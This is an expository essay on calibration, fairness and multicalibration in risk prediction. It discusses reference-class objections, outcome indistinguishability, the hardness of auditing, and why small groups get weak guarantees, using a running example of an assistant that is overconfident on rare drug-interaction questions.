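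The example rules out the competing fairness criteria, but it doesn't show that calibration is necessary for fairness. Hedden supports that claim with a short argument about evidence. If a score corresponded to different probabilities in different groups, its evidential value would depend on a person's group, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. Other writers make the point by saying that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that miscalibration is always unfair, since we don't usually consider it unfair in ordinary settings such as hiring.

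### Hu's objection

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, calls this the Same Meaning picture and argues that calibration within groups cannot support it. Defenders can answer the familiar objection that an average may not fit every member of a group by saying that scores mean the same thing *on average*. Hu instead asks which group's average they mean, since everyone belongs to many groups.

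In her example, everyone has a score of 8, which is supposed to indicate an 80% chance of the outcome. Eight groups of equal size have these actual rates:

| Race and age | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Every row averages 80%, so the score is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together. It is not calibrated by sex, because the rate is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women.

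Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. Her chance of the outcome is 80% if we group her by race or by age, 67.5% if we group her by sex, and 70% if we group her by all three. A judge can't learn from calibration by race which of these figures to use, or whether Emily's score of 8 means the same as the 8 given to Jamal, a 35-year-old black man. The two scores mean the same if we compare them by race or age, but not if we compare them by sex.

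Someone who says that calibration by race settles what the scores mean has therefore already chosen race as the reference class. Hu points out that if race is the right class for everyone, nothing else we learn about a person should change our estimate, whether it is Emily's sex, a disability, or the news that Jamal is really over 65. The classical rules for choosing a class, such as Reichenbach's, would hardly ever select race alone, and the right class probably differs from person to person.

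Hu argues that even a method for identifying each person's right class wouldn't rescue the Same Meaning picture. A judge with such a method could look up the rate in Emily's class directly and wouldn't need assurance that her score is calibrated. The picture is useful only to a judge who knows that the calibrated groups include everyone's right class but can't tell which class is right for whom, and few judges are likely to be in that position.

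### Calibration in every group

Hu argues that we can't avoid choosing groups by requiring calibration in every group, because only a perfect predictor could meet that requirement. For any imperfect predictor, we can define a group that contains just the people it gets wrong. For example, among people with a score of 80% who did not reoffend, the observed rate of reoffending is zero.

In *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, Stewart (2022) proves the claim by dividing the population into one person and everyone else. The rate in a group of one is either 0% or 100%, so calibration requires that person's score to match it. The same argument applies to every person. Even with a tolerance of five points in every group, each score must be within five points of what actually happened, so a score of 80% is never acceptable.

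The proof is correct, but it includes groups that nobody could pick out in advance. Hedden defines calibration by expected frequencies, and by that standard his coin algorithm is calibrated in every group we could form before the coins land, even though many of its predictions turn out wrong. It fails only if we wait for the results and then group all the tails together. Similarly, a judge can't know that a defendant belongs to the group of people with high scores who won't reoffend. Stewart cites Kearns and colleagues, who compare demanding fairness for such groups to overfitting.

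The table, where anyone can see the attributes in advance, is the stronger part of Hu's case. Calibration can fail even with a short list of ordinary attributes. Stewart constructs a population of six people in which no imperfect predictor is calibrated by gender, race and sexual orientation all at once. He also shows that a score can be calibrated by race and by gender but not for black women.

In the American case *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, five black women challenged layoffs based on seniority. General Motors had hired no black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in the layoffs. The court said the plaintiffs could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a combination of the two. It noted that the company had employed women before 1964.

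If scores are calibrated on separate groups, they are also calibrated on those groups combined. A court could therefore require calibration for each combination of race and gender, which would ensure calibration by race and by gender, but each group would have fewer people. Multicalibration extends this approach to large collections of overlapping groups. Hu thinks it helps a judge interpret an individual's score only if the collection includes the right class for that individual.

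### Replies, and how far the argument reaches

A defender of calibration might give up the claim about individuals and say only that women's scores, as a group, mean the same as men's. Hu answers that the algorithm scores individual women, and that there is no "woman score" apart from their individual scores. She also finds the weaker guarantee "cold comfort" to a defendant, who learns only that the scores are right on average for one of the groups she belongs to. This is a good answer for the defendant, but an official who sets bail policy for thousands of people has more use for a group average. Hu accepts that her argument may not trouble readers who value fairness to groups.

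Hedden aims at something in between, fairness to individuals *in virtue of* their group membership. Hu objects that this still assumes that the group in question determines what the score means. Hu adds that even if a woman's score is wrong, and scores for women are miscalibrated, it doesn't follow that hers is wrong because she is a woman. Sometimes we can show that it is, for instance when a model has learned a pattern that holds for the majority but not for a small minority. But to show this we need to know something about the model and the society, not just the calibration figures.

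Another philosopher, Benjamin Eva, would check only groups with social or historical significance, and would let errors inside them offset one another. In his example, an insurer scores drivers by credit rating alone:

| Drivers | Actual risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3 in 80 | 4 in 80 |
| Young, bad credit | 3 in 80 | 8 in 80 |
| Old, good credit | 2 in 80 | 4 in 80 |
| Old, bad credit | 4 in 80 | 8 in 80 |

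Old drivers with good credit get the same score as riskier young drivers, and old drivers with bad credit get the same score as safer young drivers. Eva thinks the algorithm is fair to both age groups because these differences cancel out. Hu replies that this is little consolation to the old driver with good credit, and I can't see what Eva could say to that driver.

Hu allows that calibration within groups may have some other connection to fairness, and that a failure of calibration may be a useful sign of problems elsewhere. ProPublica found, for example, that 47.5% of women with a high-risk COMPAS score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who knows only a defendant's score and sex should take that difference into account.

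In Hu's table, the score understates the risk for men by 12.5 points on average, but it is exactly right for 35-year-old black men such as Jamal. A judge who raised his figure to 92.5% because he is a man would introduce an error. Miscalibration by sex shows that some people's scores are misleading, but not whether Jamal's is one of them. Hu's argument therefore shows that we can't infer whether one person's score is right from whether the score is calibrated or miscalibrated for a group. Calibration can still be used to check how a tool performs over many people.

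### Calibration as a prediction of totals

The definition of calibration doesn't specify which groups an evaluator should check. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) point out in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* that the choice of groups is independent of the choice of calibration measure. Höltgen (2026) proposes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that groups be chosen by what is at stake.

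Höltgen starts from the view that no event has a true probability, and that every probability comes from a method that selects some facts about a situation and feeds them into a model. When doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably relied on data about women with the same genetic mutation. He thinks she was right to call this her own risk, as long as she understood that another reasonable method could have given a different figure.

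On this account, probabilities are useful because they predict totals. If their signed error over a set of events is zero, they add up to the number of events that occur, so we know how many to expect but not which ones. That number is enough if the events all matter equally. Otherwise, we need the right number at each level of importance. Höltgen proves that predictions calibrated on every set of equally important events also predict the total benefit or harm correctly.

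The assistant from the earlier example shows what happens when they aren't. It answered 10,000 questions at 90% confidence and got exactly 9,000 right. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 for an everyday question and 100 for a rare drug interaction:

| Questions | Predicted errors | Actual errors | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 980 | 882 | 980 | 882 |
| Rare drug interactions | 20 | 118 | 2,000 | 11,800 |
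| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,980 | 12,682 |

The assistant made 98 fewer everyday errors than its confidence implied and 98 more drug errors, so the total number of errors is exactly as predicted. But each drug error costs 100 and each everyday error costs 1, so the total cost exceeds the prediction by 98 × 100 − 98 × 1 = 9,702. That makes it more than four times the predicted cost.

The gap can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose a pharmacist could check any answer at a cost of 20 and would catch every mistake. An unchecked drug answer actually costs 59 on average, so checking all 200 would cost 4,000 and prevent errors costing 11,800. But a pharmacist who relied on the 90% confidence would expect an unchecked answer to cost only 10, and would decide that checking wasn't worthwhile.

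Höltgen's account also explains when grouping cases by stated probability makes sense, as weather forecasters have long done. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of 1 and getting wet without one means a loss of 3. Carrying it is then better whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. To predict the total loss from following this rule, someone needs the forecasts to be calibrated over the days with a forecast above 25% and over the days with one below it. Other people have other thresholds, and forecasts calibrated at every stated probability work for all of them. This works because the losses are the same every day. If umbrellas are less useful in high wind, calibration needs to be checked separately on windy days.

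### Whose stakes, and how many decisions

Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem is "not actually a problem", because people can choose a method that promises calibration on the sets they care about. This is good advice for whoever runs the assistant. It gives them a reason to check drug questions separately, even though these are only 2% of the total, and they don't need to find the true probability of any single answer.

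It is less help with Emily. If every error in Hu's table is equally serious, the only set to check is the whole population, and at least three methods pass. One gives everybody 80%, another gives men 92.5% and women 67.5%, and a third uses all eight rates. Emily gets 80%, 67.5% and 70% respectively. Höltgen says that calibration should not be the only standard, and that more detailed predictions let people fit their decisions better to their circumstances. This favours the third method, but it again raises the question of how far to divide the data.

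The stakes also depend on who is judging them. A court might count every mistaken detention as equally bad, whatever the defendant's race. Its predicted total could then be correct even if the scores were too high for black defendants and too low for white defendants by amounts that cancel, and the total would not show who had borne the errors. Equal stakes can justify separate checks by race only if somebody decides that errors concentrated on one race are worse than the same number spread evenly, and Höltgen's theorem takes such judgments as given.

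The number of decisions also matters. Höltgen argues that good calibration in the past gives some reason to trust a method on similar cases, because most large samples resemble the population they come from. If a method's average error over a whole population is 20 points, fewer than 1 in 200 possible samples of 500 cases would show an error below 5 points. But a patient choosing a treatment for breast cancer may face only one such decision. Höltgen accepts that calibration is too much to expect on so small a set, and doubts that a numerical cost makes sense there. He suggests that people in this position may reasonably be more cautious than they would be if they minimized expected cost, which he models by replacing the single probability with a range.

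## Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

A hospital that scores every patient's risk can rarely list in advance all the groups that will matter to its doctors and patients. Multicalibration can protect a very large number of groups without such a list. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration and gave an algorithm that achieves it.

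The motivating example for multicalibration is a mortgage lender. Suppose the members of some community are, on average, unlikely to repay. A lender might work to distinguish good risks from bad ones elsewhere, but give everyone in this community the same low probability of repayment. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are perfectly calibrated for the community, yet its creditworthy members can't get a loan. To protect them, the lender's predictions also have to be calibrated for the creditworthy members as a group.

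### Groups that someone could pick out in advance

Stewart's proof shows that multicalibration can't cover every possible group. To decide which groups it should cover, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who sees the outcomes and then picks out a group that repaid more often than the lender predicted. The lender may have been lazy and overlooked these people, or they may just have been lucky.

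Their answer depends on whether a fairly simple rule, applied to the data the lender already had, would have picked out the same people. If so, the group is computationally identifiable, and the lender's scores should have been calibrated for it. "Self-employed, under 30, no missed payments, same address for two years" is such a rule, but "people who will repay although their score is low" is not, unless something in the records distinguishes them.

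The evaluator determines the collection of groups, called C, by choosing what kind of rule can define a group. If the rules are combinations of four attributes and the records contain 50 yes-or-no attributes, C contains about 3.7 million groups, most of which have nothing to do with race or sex. The rules could also be small decision trees, which sort people by a short series of questions. At the extreme, C could contain every group that an efficient program can pick out.

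### What the definition requires

A predictor p is α-multicalibrated on C if, for every group S in C and every value v that it states for members of S,

$$\bigl|\,v-\Pr[\,y_i=1 \mid i\in S,\ p_i=v\,]\,\bigr|\le\alpha$$

after setting aside at most a fraction α of the members of S. With a tolerance of α = 0.05, between 25% and 35% of the patients over 70 with a score of 30% must have the outcome. The same must hold for smokers with a score of 30%, for women over 70 with that score if they are in the collection, and so on for every other group and score.

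A fraction α of each group is exempt because a predictor may assign some values so rarely within a group that nobody could estimate the true rate for them. With α = 0.05, the exemption also allows errors of any size in the predictions for up to one in twenty members of each group.

The tolerance applies separately to the cases at each predicted value. If it applied to errors as a share of the whole population, a poorly calibrated predictor could pass by spreading its predictions over so many values that the cases at any one value were too few to exceed the tolerance.

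Hébert-Johnson and colleagues assume that every individual has a true probability, and they state the definition in terms of these probabilities. They show that if outcomes are independent and a group is large enough, a predictor within α of the true probabilities will very probably be within 2α of the observed frequencies. Someone who, like Dawid, would rather not assume true probabilities can apply the definition directly to observed frequencies.

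### Multiaccuracy, the weaker requirement

Multiaccuracy drops the condition on the stated value. It only requires the average prediction in each group to match the group's overall rate:

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p_i-y_i \mid i\in S\,]\,\bigr|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } S \text{ in } C$$

The expression between the bars is the signed error used earlier to measure overconfidence, so errors inside a group can cancel. Suppose everyone in a group has a 50% chance of repaying, and a lender predicts 100% for half of them and 0% for the other half. The average is right, so the predictions are multiaccurate for the group, even though the lender has divided people with the same risk into good and bad risks. The earlier assistant that stated either 82% or 0% for drug questions is multiaccurate for the same reason. Neither predictor is multicalibrated, because every value they state is far from the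 observed rate.

In return, multiaccuracy is much easier to achieve. Adding the same amount to every prediction in a group corrects the group's average. Roth points out in the unfinished textbook *Uncertain* that the order of these additions makes no difference. One can therefore find them all in a single step by choosing the amounts that minimise the Brier score, as in an ordinary regression. This reduces the average error in every group to zero on the data used for the fit. The shortcut doesn't work for multicalibration, because each correction changes which cases share a stated value.

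### Correcting one group at a time

The algorithm for multicalibration makes its corrections one after another:

1. Start with any predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues begin with 50% for everyone, but the output of an existing model will do.
2. Look for a group in C and a stated value for which the observed rate differs from the stated value by more than the tolerance.
3. Change the predictions for those cases, and only those, to the observed rate.
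4. Repeat until no such group and value remain.

In the running example, the assistant states 90% confidence every time but is right on 91% of the 9,800 everyday questions and 41% of the 200 drug questions. The collection contains three groups: all questions, the 1,000 medical questions (the 200 drug questions and 800 of the everyday ones), and the drug questions. The tolerance is half a percentage point.

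Roth's version of the algorithm always makes the correction that lowers the Brier score most. Here, it first lowers the drug questions at 90% confidence to 41%, which reduces the Brier score from 0.0900 to 0.0852. The 9,800 questions still at 90% are underconfident by one percentage point, so a second correction raises them to 91%, which reduces the score to 0.0851 and leaves no violations.

An algorithm that goes through the groups in a fixed order might start with the medical questions instead, of which the assistant gets 81% right:

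| Cases corrected | Number | Old confidence | New confidence | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions at 90% | 1,000 | 90% | 81% | 0.0892 |
| Drug questions at 81% | 200 | 81% | 41% | 0.0860 |
| Medical questions at 81% | 800 | 81% | 91% | 0.0852 |
| All questions at 90% | 9,000 | 90% | 91% | 0.0851 |

The final predictions are the same, but the first correction took confidence on the 800 everyday medical questions from one point too low to ten points too low. The algorithm fixed this two steps later, once the drug questions had moved to a different value.

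### Why the corrections come to an end

Because groups overlap, correcting the predictions for one group can worsen calibration for another, so it isn't obvious that the process ever finishes. The proof that it does relies on the Brier score.

Consider the cases in one group with stated value v, and let r be their observed rate. Their average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v-y)^2\bigr]=(v-r)^2+r(1-r)$$

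Changing the stated value from v to r removes the first term and leaves the second. All other predictions stay the same. If these cases make up a share μ of the total, the overall Brier score therefore falls by exactly

$$\mu\,(v-r)^2$$

For the drug questions, this is 0.02 × 0.49² = 0.0048, which is the fall from 0.0900 to 0.0852.

The Brier score starts at no more than 1 and can't go below 0. If every correction lowers it by at least some fixed amount d, there can be at most 1/d corrections. Because the score only falls, the algorithm can't return to earlier predictions.

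Each correction can introduce a new stated value, which would split the groups into more and more pieces, and the corrections could become ever smaller. Roth prevents this by rounding all predictions to a grid with steps of size α. In his version, α limits a squared error, and the limit is looser for smaller groups. Every correction then lowers the Brier score by at least α²/4, even after rounding, so the algorithm stops in fewer than 4/α² rounds. For α = 0.01, that is fewer than 40,000 rounds, regardless of the number of groups.

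Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove the same result by tracking the squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities. The two proofs are closely related, since the expected Brier score equals this distance plus a constant that does not depend on the predictor. Roth's version has the advantage that one can measure the fall in the Brier score on real records.

Because the number of corrections is limited, a collection of groups too large to write down can still lead to a predictor that runs quickly. The finished predictor is the original one followed by a list of instructions such as "if this is a drug question and the current value is 90%, make it 41%". Its size depends on the number of corrections and on how complicated the rules for group membership are.

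Multicalibration also requires little or no loss of accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show how to turn any existing model into a multicalibrated one whose squared error is lower, or higher by at most a small multiple of α. If the new predictions differ a lot from the old ones, they are closer to the truth. Equal error rates, by contrast, can require a lender or a court to use predictions it knows to be worse.

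In practice, the algorithm uses the same sample of cases repeatedly. After each correction it checks new sets of cases, chosen based on earlier results from that sample, so it could fit accidents of the data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit how much information the algorithm gets from the sample. They check its current average for a group against the sample and return a new number only if that average is clearly wrong. They also add noise to the responses using methods from differential privacy, which studies how to publish statistics without revealing individual records. This lets them prove that the result will also hold for cases outside the sample.

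### The search for a violated group

The proof limits the number of corrections but not the time it takes to find each one. With 3.7 million groups, a computer can check them all. But if a rule may use any number of the 50 attributes, each attribute can be required, forbidden or ignored. That gives 3⁵⁰ groups, or about 7 × 10²³, which is too many to check one by one.

A faster search would have to learn from the errors which groups to check. We can label each question that the assistant answered at 90% confidence with its stated confidence minus its outcome, which is 0.9 for a wrong answer and −0.1 for a right one. The labels average zero across all 10,000 questions but 0.49 among the drug questions. The assistant is overconfident on a group exactly when the group's labels average above zero, so searching for a violated group amounts to searching for a rule that predicts the labels better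 than chance.

Learning theorists call this task weak agnostic learning. It is "agnostic" because the learner assumes nothing about how the labels were generated. It is "weak" because, if some rule in the collection beats chance by more than a set margin, the learner only has to find a rule with some predictive value. The rule it finds doesn't have to belong to the collection. Any rule that correlates with the errors can be used to adjust the predictions and reduce the squared error.

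Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that an efficient weak agnostic learner for C gives an efficient algorithm for multicalibration on the groups in C that aren't too small. They also prove that anyone who can train multicalibrated predictors can solve the weak agnostic learning problem, by training one on the labels and using the sign of its predictions as the rule. Multicalibration is therefore hard wherever agnostic learning is hard.

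Agnostic learning is hard for rich collections of groups. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, there are collections for which the time needed grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. This is the worst case, and the errors of a real medical model may be far easier to find than errors designed to be hidden. But if an auditor's software finds no violated group in a rich collection, that doesn't prove there are none, because the software may have missed one.

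The same obstacle arises in related problems. For predictions made one after another, *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) avoids listing every group by using an agnostic learner that works as the cases arrive. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) reduces testing a decision-based measure of calibration to agnostic learning. For predictions with more than two possible outcomes, *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) cites proofs by Gopalan and colleagues that finding a violation is computationally hard for expressive classes of checks.

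### Checking a predictor that someone else trained

A regulator who receives a finished risk score has to estimate how far that score is from being multicalibrated. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) shows that this can be harder than training a multicalibrated predictor from scratch.

Okoroafor assumes that both parties have a fast subroutine for searching the collection of groups. The subroutine takes a set of cases with positive and negative weights and returns the group that best separates the positive from the negative. Training is efficient with this subroutine, but under a standard assumption of complexity theory, there are collections for which no efficient algorithm can estimate a given predictor's multicalibration error even to within a small constant factor.

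The difficulty comes from the signs of the errors. A model might be overconfident about a group at 90%, underconfident at 70% and overconfident at 40%, and the group's total error adds up the sizes of these gaps regardless of sign. The subroutine can only search for one pattern of signs at a time. With 10 stated values there are 1,024 patterns, which is manageable, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰. The company doesn't have to measure the error because its training method guarantees that it is small.

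A regulator could instead measure the swap multicalibration error, which allows a different group for each stated value, so the worst group at 90% need not be the worst at 70%. The regulator can then search each value separately, and 100 values need only 200 searches. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so if the swap error is low, the ordinary error is too. A high swap error is harder to interpret, because it may combine the errors of many groups, none of which has a large error in total. Estimating the swap error also takes more data.

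For sufficiently rich collections of groups, a company that relies on the fast subroutine may also need up to about 1/ε times as many cases as one that could check every group, where ε is the tolerated error.

### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

A model's predictions can also be used to simulate outcomes. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) propose judging a predictor by whether anyone can tell the simulated outcomes from real ones.

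Suppose a medical board wants to check a program that predicts five-year survival. It receives the file of a randomly chosen patient, with an outcome attached. The outcome is either what really happened to the patient or the result of a weighted coin toss. If the program gave the patient a 70% chance, the coin says "survived" with probability 70%. The board applies some procedure A, which returns 1 or 0. The predictor p is outcome indistinguishable for a set of such procedures if, for every A in the set,

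$$\Bigl|\Pr\bigl[A(i,y_i;p)=1\bigr]-\Pr\bigl[A(i,\tilde y_i;p)=1\bigr]\Bigr|\le\varepsilon$$

Here i is a random case, y_i is its real outcome and ỹ_i is the simulated one. The p after the semicolon stands for whatever A may learn about the predictor.

For the assistant, one such procedure returns 1 if the question concerns a rare drug interaction and the answer is right. It returns 1 for 82 of the 10,000 questions with real outcomes, and for about 180 with outcomes simulated at 90% confidence. The gap is 0.98 percentage points, which is the group's share (2%) times its error (49 points). When the confidence is corrected to 41%, the simulation also gives about 82, and the gap disappears.

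Dwork and colleagues call these procedures distinguishers. They can expose a bad predictor, but unlike the tests in the older forecasting literature, they have no pass mark. Forecasters wanted to pass those tests, and a fair test had to be one that true probabilities would pass. A distinguisher can check anything, for instance whether two groups of patients survive at equal rates. If the real rates are unequal, a good predictor should produce simulated outcomes that are just as unequal. It counts against the predictor equally whether the distinguisher returns 1 too often or too rarely on simulated outcomes compared with real ones.

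### How much a test may know about the predictor

Dwork and colleagues define four levels, which differ in what the test receives besides the case and its outcome:

| Level | Additional information | Corresponding guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No access | None | Multiaccuracy |
| Sample access | The prediction for this case | Multicalibration |
| Oracle access | Predictions for any cases the test asks about | Stronger than multicalibration |
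| Code access | The predictor's full program | At least as strong as oracle access |

The correspondence with multiaccuracy follows from the drug example. Every group defines a test that returns 1 when a case belongs to the group and the outcome occurred. Conversely, every test defines two groups: the cases for which it would return 1 if the outcome occurred, and the cases for which it would return 1 if the outcome did not occur. A predictor with accurate averages in both groups can't fail the test by much.

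Tests at the second level can also use the stated confidence, which is what multicalibration adds to multiaccuracy. In the earlier example, the assistant stated 82% for half of the drug questions and 0% for the other half. A test that uses only questions and outcomes does not detect the problem, because about 82 of the 200 answers are right in both the real and simulated versions. A test that also uses the stated confidence can return 1 whenever an answer given at 0% is right, which happens for 41 real answers and no simulated ones.

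The translation loses some precision. The theorem requires tests with ε = 0.000005 to guarantee multicalibration with a tolerance of 0.05, for groups of at least 2% of cases and ten stated values. The reverse direction loses less, since multicalibration with tolerance ε/4 on the right groups ensures indistinguishability with tolerance ε. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) also treats calibration and multiaccuracy as forms of computational indistinguishability, and uses them to prove a result in complexity theory.

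Dwork and colleagues construct predictors for all four levels with much the same method as before. They look for a test that detects a difference, adjust the predictions to reduce it, and repeat. Each adjustment reduces the squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities by at least 3ε²/4, so there are at most about 1.3/ε² rounds.

At the first two levels, the predictor is only moderately larger than the tests it has to pass. At the third level, its size can grow exponentially as ε shrinks, and at the fourth level it can grow even faster. Dwork and colleagues also give evidence that some of this growth is unavoidable. They construct outcomes from a series of increasingly hard problems that involve counting fully connected sets of points in a network. A test for the third problem can query the predictor for solutions to the second and use them to check its answer to the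 third. Every test is quick because the predictor does most of the computation, but a predictor that passes all of them has to solve the hardest problem. The result assumes that no method for this kind of counting is much faster than the known ones.

"Outcome Indistinguishability" concludes that auditors of risk scores used in court should at least be able to query the program, since a list of past predictions supports only weaker tests. If auditors must ask all their questions before they see the case, they gain essentially nothing over the second level, where they see the score for each case but cannot query the program. They have to be able to follow up on a particular defendant, for example by asking what the score would have been with one arrest fewer. The proof relies on artificial outcomes, so it shows that such access can expose errors that past predictions would not, but not how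 often it would do so for a tool like COMPAS.

### Groups and tests outside the collection

Multicalibration does not guarantee calibration for a group outside the collection. In the running example, suppose the evaluator had listed all questions and medical questions, but not drug interactions. The algorithm would lower the medical questions to 81%, raise the rest to 91% and stop, because both listed groups would then be calibrated at every stated value. The assistant would still be overconfident by 40 points on the drug questions, and its underconfidence on the 800 everyday medical questions would have grown from one point to ten. The Brier score would have improved, and the evaluator could truthfully report that the assistant was multicalibrated.

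An unlisted group can thus end up worse off than before. Similarly, a predictor that passes every test in one set may fail a test outside it. A richer collection leaves fewer groups unprotected but makes the search harder.

The guarantee also doesn't make up for missing data or correct for past discrimination. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that if a lender made few loans to a community in the past, there may be too few records to learn which members would repay. If the only recorded attribute is membership in the community, no rule can pick out its creditworthy members. And if past discrimination has lowered people's salaries, a multicalibrated predictor will correctly predict that they are less likely to repay. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues regard correcting for that injustice as a separate task that may need different methods.

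### Passing every test without being right

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients are certain to have a heart attack and the other 500 are certain not to, but no efficient procedure can use their records to tell which are which. A predictor that gives all of them 50% is 50 percentage points away from every patient's true probability. It is still calibrated in every group that anyone could efficiently pick out, and no efficient test at the first two levels can distinguish its simulated heart attacks from the real ones.

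Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their constructions show it is possible to learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection can detect. They also consider a stricter standard, under which a test could compare the predictions with the true probabilities. When the true probabilities are all near 0 or 1, one very simple test would force the predictions close to them. But nobody could run that test, because true probabilities can't be observed.

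The two kinds of patient might be indistinguishable because the records contain the answer in a form that would take too long to decode, or because they don't contain it at all. A person's genome, for example, identifies them uniquely, identical twins aside, but doesn't determine whether they will repay a loan.

In the second case, better records can help. If the hospital introduces a blood test that separates the two kinds of patient, it can add the results to its records and allow tests that use them. The 50% predictions will fail those tests at once, and the hospital can correct them without starting again. Correcting a large error brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities, so only a limited number of new measurements can expose large errors. Until somebody thinks of the blood test, though, the hospital can't know that 50% is wrong for every patient.

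## Why small groups get the weakest guarantees

A rare group can get very little protection even if it is on the evaluator's list. This is partly because some definitions of multicalibration allow much larger errors for small groups than other definitions do.

### Definitions that allow small groups larger errors

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied multicalibration to the confidence of language models. Their definition squares the gap between stated confidence and accuracy at each confidence level in a group, and averages the result over the group's cases. If v is a stated confidence, r_v the share of right answers the group gets at that confidence, and μ the group's share of all cases, the definition requires

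$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v-r_v)^2 \mid \text{group}\bigr]\le\frac{\alpha}{\mu}$$

The limit is α for the whole population and rises as the group shrinks. In the running example, the assistant is overconfident by 49 points on the rare drug questions, so its squared error there is 0.49² = 0.24. These questions make up 2% of the total, so with α = 0.005 their limit is 0.005/0.02 = 0.25, and the assistant passes. It also passes for medical and everyday questions, so an evaluator could truthfully call it multicalibrated on a list of groups that includes drug interactions, without correcting anything.

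Multiplying both sides by μ shows that a group passes the definition if correcting it would lower the overall Brier score by no more than α. For the drug questions, the fall was 0.0048. The definition is a sensible rule for deciding when to stop making corrections, but a pharmacist can learn very little from it about the answers she will get. A group whose share is below α can't fail, because its limit is above 1.

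Other definitions treat small groups differently. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, describe the usual requirement as a constant tolerance ε on the error multiplied by the group's share. They also prove results for a stricter version, in which the tolerance shrinks with the square root of the share. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues hold every group to the same error α, but only if its share is at least some minimum γ. The table gives the largest error each rule allows, in percentage points, for a group in which every case has the same stated confidence:

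| Group share | Squared error at most α/μ (α = 0.005) | Share-weighted error at most ε (ε = 0.01) | Share-weighted error at most ε√μ (ε = 0.01) | Same error for all (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 20% | 16 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 2% | 50 | 50 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.5% | any | any | 14 | 5, if γ allows |

The assistant's 49-point error passes the first two rules but fails the stricter ones, which require more data. According to the bounds of Haghtalab and colleagues, the square-root version may need about 1/ε times as many cases as the constant tolerance, or 100 times as many when ε = 0.01.

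An evaluator who prefers the first rule can choose a smaller α. To hold a 2% group to 5 points, α has to fall a hundredfold, to 0.00005. But the whole population must then be accurate to within 0.7 points, which is stricter than intended, and the guaranteed limit on the number of corrections, 4/α², rises from 160,000 to 1.6 billion. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) still uses the α/μ limit, even though it treats calibration on high-risk topics such as medicine as a requirement in its own right. Under this limit, a high-risk topic that few people ask about gets a looser limit than a common one.

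### How many cases a rare group needs

Suppose the evaluator insists on the same tolerance for every group. To estimate an accuracy r to within d, with 95% confidence, takes about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,r(1-r)}{d^2}$$

labelled answers. For the drug questions, with r = 0.41 and d = 0.05, that is about 370. If the evaluator samples questions at random, only one in fifty will concern a rare drug interaction, so she needs to label about 18,600. If the assistant used ten confidence levels equally often on these questions, and she wanted similar precision at each level, she would need roughly ten times as many.

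The number of groups matters much less than their size. The rules described earlier, which combine four of 50 attributes, produce 3.7 million groups. With a standard correction for multiple tests, being 95% sure that the estimates for all of them are within 5 points at once requires only about 3,100 people per group, up from 370 for a single group. The total sample needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to a group's share of the population.

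Evaluators leave out the smallest groups because guaranteeing calibration for them can require a very large number of cases. The number that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove sufficient grows as 1/(α^5.5 γ^1.5), so lowering the minimum share γ from 20% to 2% multiplies it by 32. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.02, and ignoring constants and a logarithm, the formula gives five billion cases. That figure covers the worst possible data and doesn't indicate how many cases a hospital would need. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, for example, excludes groups that make up less than 0.1% of its sample.

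Another response is to keep the small groups but give them less weight. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, tested what happens without such weights. They trained a model to predict which of 134,094 Californian households had a tablet computer, and compared its errors across up to 1,000 groups, some with only ten members. For each group, they found the range of predicted probabilities with the largest sum of signed errors, and divided that sum by the group's size.

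A standard recalibration cut the model's error over all households from 5.7 points to 0.4, but the error in the worst group rose from 41 points to 53. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have scored about 19 points in that group on average by chance, and picking the worst of a thousand groups raises the error expected by chance further. Guy and colleagues conclude that this unweighted measure mostly reflects noise from the smallest groups.

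They therefore divide each group's error by the error that chance would produce in a calibrated model. With these weights, the worst-group figure fell from 5.7 points to 1.7, in line with the overall improvement. When the stated probabilities are similar across groups, the weighting amounts to multiplying a group's error by the square root of its share, which reduces the drug questions' error from 49 points to 6.9.

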